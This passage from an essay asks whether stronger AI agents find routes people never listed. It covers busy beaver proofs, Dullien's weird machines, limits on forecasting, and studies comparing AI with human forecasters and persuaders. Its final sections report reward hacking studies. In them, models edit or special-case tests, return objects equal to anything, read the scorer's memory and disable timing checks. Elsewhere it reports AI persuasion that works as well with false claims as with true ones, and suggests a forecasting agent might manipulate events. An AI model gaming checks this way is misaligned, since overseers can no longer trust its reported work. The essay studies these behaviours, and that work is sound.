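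Chess can't do this because it has a finite number of positions, whereas a game of *Magic* can contain any number of creatures. The proof doesn't mean that ordinary games are unpredictable, since almost none of them contain a Turing machine. *Magic* also remains narrow, in the sense used earlier for chess, with respect to everything except the result. The program on the tape might search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture, but it can affect the players only by ending their game.

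Adding choices seems to make the problem harder. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) describes a version in which players choose whole numbers in successive rounds, and those numbers become the inputs to a program that searches for a solution to an equation. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) claims Turing completeness for a newer card game from Riot Games.

### The fifth busy beaver

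A question that nobody can answer in general may still have a provable answer in a particular case. The busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how far such proofs can go. The busy beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols that starts on a tape of zeros and eventually stops. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$, because it could then be used to decide whether any such machine stops. A machine still running after $S(n)$ steps would never stop, and no program can decide this for every machine.

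The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and the next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online group, many of them amateurs, completed a computer-checked proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

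A five-state machine has ten entries in its rule table, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can be filled in 21 ways, so there are $21^{10} \approx 1.67 \times 10^{13}$ machines, about as many as there are sequences of ten tools. Leaving out machines that duplicate others reduced this to 181,385,789, and the proof establishes whether each one stops.

If a machine stops soon enough, running it is an easy way to show that it stops. To show that a machine never stops, the group mostly used the argument about safe states, looking for a set of situations that includes the start, that no step can leave, and that contains no stopping point. Suppose a program starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and stops if it reaches 7. We can tell that it never stops without following its steps, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd.

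The group wrote programs that search for such sets automatically. An improved version of a technique that the programmer Georgi Georgiev used in 2003 resolved more than 99.87 per cent of the machines that were not simple loops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into a loop. At a billion steps per second, it would still be behaving chaotically after running for the age of the universe, and someone watching it could not tell whether it was about to stop.

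Adding a sixth state makes the problem much harder. The current six-state record-holder runs for more steps than a tower of exponents $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Whether some six-state machines stop also depends on what look like hard open problems in mathematics. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false, and a 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove that the machine never stops.

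Proofs quickly get harder as machines grow, but a developer usually doesn't have to answer questions about arbitrary programs. They can run only the programs that come with a proof of safety and refuse all the others, including some safe ones. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of checker, because the checker doesn't have to classify every program correctly. But refusing safe programs makes an agent less useful, and the loss may be large if its best ideas are too complicated to prove safe.

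### Weird machines

Even a program that allows very little composition has to run on real hardware, and a fault can give an attacker more freedom than the developer intended. Security researcher Thomas Dullien explains how this happens in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts with the intended machine, the one the developer wants, which by definition has no bugs. His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes $q$ requests should have a chance of at most $q/2^{32}$ of learning someone else's secret.

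The developer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that imitates the intended machine. Some arrangements of the computer's memory represent states of that machine, and others are brief intermediate steps between them. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. A programming mistake, a hardware fault that flips a bit, or a corrupted copy of the program can put the computer into one.

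The program usually doesn't detect this. It keeps applying its normal steps to memory that no longer makes sense, and each step typically turns one weird state into another. The attacker's inputs determine which steps run, so the inputs are in effect instructions for a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. To exploit a flaw, an attacker brings the program into a suitable normal state, triggers the fault, and then sends inputs that make the weird machine break a rule the developer cared about.

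A weird machine's instructions are whatever the original program happens to do to broken memory, and people have to discover them by experiment, which helps explain why experts are often wrong about what is possible. Dullien mentions flaws in the Sendmail and Apache server programs, and random bit flips in memory chips, that large parts of the field thought no attacker could use until somebody did. He also criticises defences that block one technique, because attackers have to get around such a defence only once and can then reuse the method against the same program. KataGo's developers had the same trouble when they trained it against particular ring attacks.

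Dullien expects more complicated programs to give attackers more powerful weird machines, though he says the theory is at an early stage. If he is right, a stronger agent should find uses for flaws that human experts have dismissed. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, which fits this prediction, although it is the company's own assessment.

### A program that one fault cannot break

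Dullien then assumes an attacker who can stop the server at any moment, flip any one bit in memory outside seven protected cells, and let it continue. He compares two versions of the server that do exactly the same job.

One version keeps its pairs in linked lists, in which each pair comes with the address of the next. If the attacker flips a bit in one of these addresses, the server starts reading from the wrong place, and a few ordinary requests are then enough to extract the other person's secret. The second version keeps the pairs in a plain row of slots and searches from the beginning every time. In the slides for a talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), Dullien goes through what a flip can do to it:

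| What the flip changes | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A stored password | The attacker can use the new password only if they knew the old one |
| A stored secret | The attacker still needs the password |
| The password half of an empty slot | A request with that password returns 0 and clears the slot |
| The secret half of an empty slot | The server treats the slot as empty and later overwrites it |

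A flip that leaves two slots with the same password is also harmless, according to the paper. Dullien argues that an attacker who can't flip bits could get every useful effect of the flip by making at most 10,000 extra requests, mostly to fill empty slots and clear them again. By this argument, the flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which is a chance of about one in 430,000.

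The proof assumes that the server is secure when nobody flips a bit, and Dullien leaves readers to verify two of its steps by inspecting the code. It also covers only one flip in a 45-line program. But it bounds what any attacker can do with that flip, however clever they are. Dullien didn't need to imagine attackers' strategies, because he could list the few states they might start from and show that none of them helps an attacker. The row of slots is slower than the linked lists, but its memory contains no addresses for an attacker to redirect.

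Dullien distinguishes proving a program unexploitable from proving it correct, which shows that nothing in the software itself can lead to a weird state. An unexploitable program stays safe even after it enters a weird state, at least for the kinds of fault the proof covers. Verified software could also benefit from a proof of unexploitability, since faults can come from parts of the system that a correctness proof leaves out.

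He also objects to researchers who demonstrate an attack's power by showing that it is Turing-complete, meaning that it allows any computation. A program can offer users unlimited computation without breaking any security rules, as the *Magic* machine does. An attack should be judged by whether it lets the attacker break a rule, and a weird machine far too simple to run arbitrary programs may be enough for that.

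### The uses of a screwdriver

The halting problem concerns exact objects such as programs. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli make a broader claim about physical things, arguing that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scratch someone's back. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch.

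They draw on a theory of evolution that Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) set out in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Swim bladders, which fish use to control their buoyancy, probably evolved from lungs, and feathers kept animals warm before animals used them to fly. According to this theory, nobody could have stated such possibilities in advance.

Kauffman and Roli make three points about the uses of an object:

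- Their number is indefinite, since new ones appear as the world changes. Nobody could have short-circuited an electrical connection with a screwdriver in 1265.
- They have no natural order.
- Nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that its corners can crack coconuts.

Kauffman and Roli conclude that the uses don't form a mathematical set, so no mathematics based on set theory can predict which new uses will emerge. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), they call this "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", and say that a formal proof would have to use the set theory they reject. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the argument.

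The examples are persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Things without a natural order can still be listed, as the contents of a kitchen drawer can, and the members of a set don't have to be deducible from one another.

Kauffman and Roli also appeal to the axiom of extensionality, which states that two sets are identical if they have the same members. They say it fails because nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. But the axiom doesn't require anyone to prove this. Consider the set of even numbers above 2 and the set of even numbers that are the sum of two primes. Mathematicians accept both as sets, although nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that they are identical. Similarly, the programs that eventually stop form a set, although no method can always tell which programs belong to it.

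An algorithm can even list descriptions of every use, if a description is any string of letters and spaces. It would print all the strings in order of length, including "use it to short an electrical connection". Kauffman and Roli anticipate something like this when they say the words for new uses don't exist yet. They also mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book, where a book's meaning depends on its reader. A reader in 1265 would not have understood the sentence about electricity.

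They are right about this, but a route can be on the list and still be useless to a reader who can't recognise it. The argument therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that people can't pick out all the uses that would work, because that depends on facts and objects they don't yet know about.

In the published peer review of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer asked whether the inability to list every option is a limit of people or of the world. The reviewer pointed out that the positions and movements of all an organism's molecules might in principle describe everything it could do, even if nobody could carry out the calculation. Kauffman and Roli answered that the limit lies in the world, yet their article also says that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". If the limit is human, a stronger agent may see many uses that people miss. If it lies in the world,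 the agent can't list every use either, but it doesn't need a list to find new ones, just as evolution, by Kauffman and Roli's account, found the swim bladder without one.

Published criticism has mostly concerned other parts of the theory. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, accepts Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument but objects that Kauffman hasn't explained the metaphysics they require, such as how a whole organism can cause its own parts to exist. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* objects to the idea that information has built-in meaning. Neither objection settles whether someone who can't list an object's uses could still limit the effects of those uses.

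We can sometimes know something about every option in a set too large to list. Kauffman and Roli point out that there are about $10^{260}$ possible proteins made of 200 amino acids. Even if every particle in the universe made a new protein at every instant, making them all once would take about $10^{120}$ times the age of the universe. (They give $10^{37}$, but their own inputs lead to the larger number.) Yet chemists know that if any of these proteins acts as a catalyst, it can't change the balance between ingredients and products at which a reaction settles, because it speeds up the reaction and its reverse by the same factor.

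The bound holds only if nothing else supplies energy. Cells routinely get around it by coupling one reaction to another that releases energy. The same condition applies to the screwdriver, which Kauffman and Roli always describe as used "alone or with other things". Someone in 1265 might have reasoned that a screwdriver can do no more damage than the arm that holds it, but this stopped being true once a screwdriver could touch a wire connected to a power station.

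## Can a domain leave a stronger agent nothing to find?

Anyone who calls a fair coin before the toss will be right about half the time, and a superintelligence would do no better. It might understand the physics of a tumbling coin far better than we do, but it would have to call the toss before there was anything to measure.

The fifth proposed criterion, headroom, is the gap between the best human performance in a domain and the best performance possible. A domain can be vast, poorly understood and open-ended but have almost no headroom, so that a stronger agent could gain little over a skilled person. Some domains have little headroom because the task is easy, as tic-tac-toe is for adults, and others because chance affects the result so much that extra skill soon stops helping.

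### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think chess gives people the wrong intuition about superintelligence. Machines win at chess because they are fast, and a person working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. But most real work needs neither long calculations at high speed nor quick reactions. When work does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole.

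"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, it argues, trained people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that chance makes unavoidable.

A common way of scoring forecasts makes the idea exact. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the available information is $p$, and a forecaster says $q$. The forecaster's average score is

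$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the part a better forecaster could remove. If the right forecast is 70 per cent and someone says 60 per cent, their average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The first forecaster is ten points off but still gets three-quarters of the possible improvement over guessing.

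The first term is irreducible only for a fixed set of information. An agent that reads more, or measures something nobody else has measured, may have a $p$ closer to 0 or 1. So even if people make nearly perfect use of what they know, a stronger agent may still do better by knowing more.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", "particularly" when the humans work in teams, "and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "the task of persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (events that a calibrated forecaster rates 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time).

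### Chaos and the forecast horizon

For some systems, physics sets a limit on forecasting. A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size $\delta$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, it reaches $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable size $a$, which happens at the forecast horizon

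$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{\delta}.$$

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon very little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. Suppose errors grow at a rate of one per day, multiplying by about 2.7 every day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ days to the horizon, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 6.9 days. Extending a 15-day forecast to 30 days would take measurements more than three million times more precise.

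The path of a pinball can be predicted only seconds ahead. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than a centimetre in 12 bounces. No amount of intelligence can reduce the starting error to zero, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the ball's position and speed together.

This limit applies only to details. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Delhi on a particular afternoon next year, but anyone can predict that July will be wetter than December. A stronger agent might find regularities of this kind that we have missed. It is also hard to say which systems the limit covers. Single neurons and small groups of them can behave chaotically, but we don't know whether this makes a person's decisions unpredictable. If it does, an agent would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over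 a long period.

### Steering without forecasting

An agent that can keep correcting a system may not need to forecast it far ahead. Good pinball players keep the ball where the flippers can reach it and react to each bounce, rather than working out where it will be after 12 bounces. In the example above, an agent that can measure the system and nudge it once a day only has to forecast one day ahead. Chaos can even help such an agent, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later.

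People also get around bad forecasts by choosing plans that don't depend on them. We can't predict next winter's storms, so we build roofs. An AI system that knows a forecast is impossible would presumably do the same.

Steering also has limits. The agent has to keep watching and pushing, because a chaotic system soon drifts once the agent loses contact. It also needs to know which push to make, so it can't control the weather just by waving an arm. Other agents can undo its pushes if they react faster, and they can make themselves hard to steer by basing some decisions on a random source that the agent can't influence.

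So a limit on forecasting is a weaker bound than it seems. It covers an AI system that only answers questions about the future, provided people don't act on the answers in ways that change the outcome. It leaves open most of what a system that can act repeatedly might achieve.

### Has AI beaten the best forecasters?

Metaculus is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are ranked by accuracy. It runs a seasonal Cup of about 50 questions, open to both people and AI programs (bots). In spring 2026, people came first and second and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. At that point, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent.

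A bot won the contest on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the questions included the price of oil as well as politics. Luck also matters a lot over 50 questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were there again when Alexander checked partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

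ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in past tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. However, the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which becomes less reliable over time.

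Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the figure comes from the institute itself. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecaster median, had beaten the price they were given as of 11 August. Because a market price combines many people's judgements, this could mean that people working together are close to the limit of forecasting, or that today's systems are still not very good.

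The closest match to Narayanan and Kapoor's terms is Metaculus's FutureEval tournament, which sets ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on the same questions and combines each side's forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, covers the spring round, in which the professionals did better on 64 per cent of 99 questions but the bots often won by larger margins. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals over time, where zero is a tie:

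| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

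Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has therefore held so far, since it allows AI to match people and rules out only a meaningful lead. But bots would match people now whether they had reached a ceiling or were about to pull ahead. Alexander expects it to become clear in the next year or two which is happening.

The prediction also depends on what counts as a simple automated tool. Many human forecasters already use AI for research. If a person could consult the bot itself, they could copy its forecast and never do much worse than the bot, so the prediction could hardly fail.

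### How much room is left in forecasting?

Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten), tried to estimate how accurate forecasts can get. He was replying to Daniel Reeves, whose 2010 study with colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on cinema takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

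Alexander thinks sports are a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches close. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than guessing 50 per cent every time. Metaculus's professionals improve on the same guess by 0.13 on their own questions, so there is more that a forecaster can know about those questions.

He then makes three rough guesses by analogy. One assumes that top forecasters are as far from perfect as top chess players, who lose to engines even when the engine starts more than two pawns down. Another assumes that AI will improve on people by as much as the markets improved on simple models. By these guesses, if a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average move the forecast to between 54 and 62 per cent. He admits that some of the arithmetic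 is guesswork, but still puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70 per cent.

An agent that can bet on many events can make a lot of money from small errors, so even going from 50 to 54 per cent can be valuable. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, costs 60 cents and is worth 70, the buyer earns 17 per cent on average. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. One big winner among many traders may owe a lot to luck. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

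These tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen, but an agent choosing between plans needs to know what will happen if it carries out each one. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that the experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best people on them. Equal scores in a tournament therefore don't establish that AI plans as well as people do.

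### Has AI beaten the best persuaders?

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

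The human side had a lot of help. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
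|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

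The AI normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how much opinions shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones.

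Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

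None of this meets the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly, and £1 is a weaker test still. The human persuaders also had no tools during the conversations, and the website blocked copying and pasting, so they couldn't use prepared answers. A test that met the terms would have to involve persuading people to harm themselves, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve.

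| Evidence | Trained human opponents? | Task named in the prediction? | AI clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Some | In part | In one contest |
| ForecastBench | Yes, but from 2024 | In part | No |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Yes, as a team | In part | No |
| Policy opinions | Yes | No | Yes |
| £1 donations | Yes | Barely | Yes |

The experiments do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed rarely matters outside games and a few technical jobs, and that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion. In these conversations, speed and volume accounted for most or all of the AI's lead, and the best debaters fell well short of what was possible. A defender of the prediction could reply that this holds only for text chats between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people may do better face to face,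 or with an audience that already trusts them.

### Better performance and new routes

An agent can outperform humans without finding an unlisted route. The AI seems to have persuaded people by giving them a lot of facts quickly, a strategy any campaigner could have listed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* similarly attributes the forecasting bots' advantage to fast, thorough research, such as reading election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. A diligent person with enough time and a translator could do the same.

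A weak agent can also find something new. The Go program that beat KataGo with the ring attack loses to amateurs, so a test of its general skill would have suggested that it had found nothing new.

A ceiling in one domain is also weak evidence of ceilings in others. Alexander suggested that if forecasting bots level off near the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for a while. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that this gives them too much credit. The objection seems right, because whether a ceiling applies to other domains depends on its cause. If chaos limits forecasters, that is no evidence of a ceiling in mathematics, which doesn't require predicting chaotic systems.

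Even a real ceiling on performance applies only to certain ways of improving the score. The formula for the Brier score treats the chance of the event, $p$, as fixed, but an agent that can influence the event can change $p$. If it raises the chance from 70 to 95 per cent and forecasts accordingly, its irreducible error falls from 0.21 to less than 0.05, although it is no better at forecasting. People already do this. Alexander mentions gamblers on prediction markets who threatened journalists to make them suppress information that would have lost the gamblers their bets. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts has more reason to try something similar once it can gain little more by forecasting honestly.

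## Which criterion best predicts routes that no one listed?

Once people know about the ring attack, they can easily explain why Go contained an unforeseen strategy and large Nim did not. A safety team has to judge a domain in advance, deciding how far to trust its own list of routes with no record of what a stronger agent would do there.

To test a criterion fairly, someone would first use it to classify a domain as rich or narrow, without knowing what any strong agent has done there, and record the answer. Someone else would then list every route they can think of to a particular result. Next, a stronger agent would pursue that result, and people would compare its route with the list. If the route was unlisted, they would record whether it was an unforeseen move, an out-of-model route or an unrecognisable one. The criterion does well if unlisted routes turn up in the domains classified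 as rich and not in the others.

Nobody seems to have fully tested this. The nearest evidence comes from research on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted. Some studies vary the agent's strength, and others vary the task.

### Stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty reward formulas, called proxies, and paired each with a "true" reward that measured what people wanted, but trained the agents only on the proxies. They then made the agents' neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation, and measured both rewards.

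In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. People want short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, agents stopped on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition and found one for four of the nine proxies. Larger networks lowered the true reward for those four and for one more.

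Unusually, the paper also reports the four proxies that did no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents flew better and scored more points in the real game too. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so that it survived without flying anywhere.

Blocking the slip road was an unforeseen move, since the agent used only the accelerator it had from the start. The frozen plane was an out-of-model route. Pan and colleagues tried four proxies in the traffic simulator, and three lowered the true reward while the fourth did not. None of the five criteria can explain this difference, because they describe the domain, which stayed much the same while the goal changed.

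For language models, the effect of strength is less clear. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks that come with automatic tests. They altered a test so that it contradicted the instructions. In one task, the right answer to a counting question is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. Stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

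These rates depend on both whether a model can find a route and whether it then takes it. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of one set of impossible tasks under loose instructions and on 1 per cent under strict ones, though it was equally able to cheat both times. A low rate may therefore come from good training or careful wording, so it is poor evidence that the domain is narrow.

### Different tasks

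*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares how often the same model cheats on different tasks. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a suite of tasks called HCAST. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

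METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on, so it had in effect tried to list the possible routes. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program. Its submission searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

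METR suggests that the difference between the suites arose because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. If so, this supports the third criterion, since the scorer was a layer outside the task that the model could inspect and use. METR also gives two other explanations, that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

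*ImpossibleBench* reports a similar gap between suites. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software with many files, and on 2.9 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a single function. Here too, the tools differed between the suites. Zhong and colleagues got better evidence by changing the models' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but left other ways to cheat.

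The models' instructions prohibited only one way of cheating, which was editing the tests. The models edited them anyway and also found three other methods. They wrote code that recognised the test and gave it a special answer, returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or kept a record of earlier calls so that the same question could get two different answers. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of their cheating on one set of tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, so read-only access worked best on those models.

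Harder tasks don't reliably produce more cheating. On SWE-bench, models cheated most on the impossible versions of the easiest tasks, perhaps because even cheating requires some understanding of the software. But in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that most models cheated more as puzzles got harder. The puzzles were text games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, each paired with a simulated file system that contained planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution or a buggy copy of the game's code.

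This is close to a laboratory version of the layer criterion, because the game stays narrow and only the surroundings grow. Twelve models used a planted shortcut in 17 per cent of their trials on average. The rate didn't follow skill closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in about 10 per cent of trials and GLM-5.1 in about 26 per cent, although they won similar shares of the games in which they didn't cheat (58 and 57 per cent). However, the study can't measure unlisted routes, because the researchers wrote the list of shortcuts and their software detects nothing else.

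*BAITBENCH* (2026) has the same limitation. It planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57 per cent of the submissions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 16 to 83 per cent across task types and fell as the datasets got larger. This is some evidence against size as a predictor, although dataset size is only loosely related to the number of things an agent can do.

### Longer tasks

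If composition creates routes, long tasks should have more of them than short ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like tasks containing shortcuts, such as a folder of answers that the grader had left in the workspace. Some runs linked up to seven tasks, each depending on the result of the one before. Models used exploits more often in longer chains, in an average of 8.1 per cent of runs at length five.

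Part of that rise must be simple arithmetic, because a run with five tasks has five chances to go wrong. If each task alone carries a 1.7 per cent chance of an exploit, five independent tasks carry

$$1 - (1 - 0.017)^5 \approx 8\%.$$

The trend supports composition only if the rate grows faster than this. The kind of exploit is better evidence. In chains, models most often made up an intermediate result to skip the work that should have produced it, a route that doesn't exist in a task with only one step.

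Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared 30 programming projects in *SpecBench*, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The models could see tests of each feature alone, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between the two scores measured how much the visible score overstated the program's quality. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length.

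Zhao and colleagues attribute this to composition, because interactions between features multiply faster than the tests. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. But a gap can also arise without cheating, when a model fails to make the parts work together. That probably explains why weaker models had larger gaps, the opposite of the general trend in *ImpossibleBench*. Some cheating was unmistakable, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected output for each test. Program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

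*SWE-Marathon* (2026) looked for cheating in coding tasks that take an agent many hours. In 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one run included an attempt to cheat, and several attempts took more than 30 steps. The length of the tasks gave the agents more to try, but none of the attempts earned any reward.

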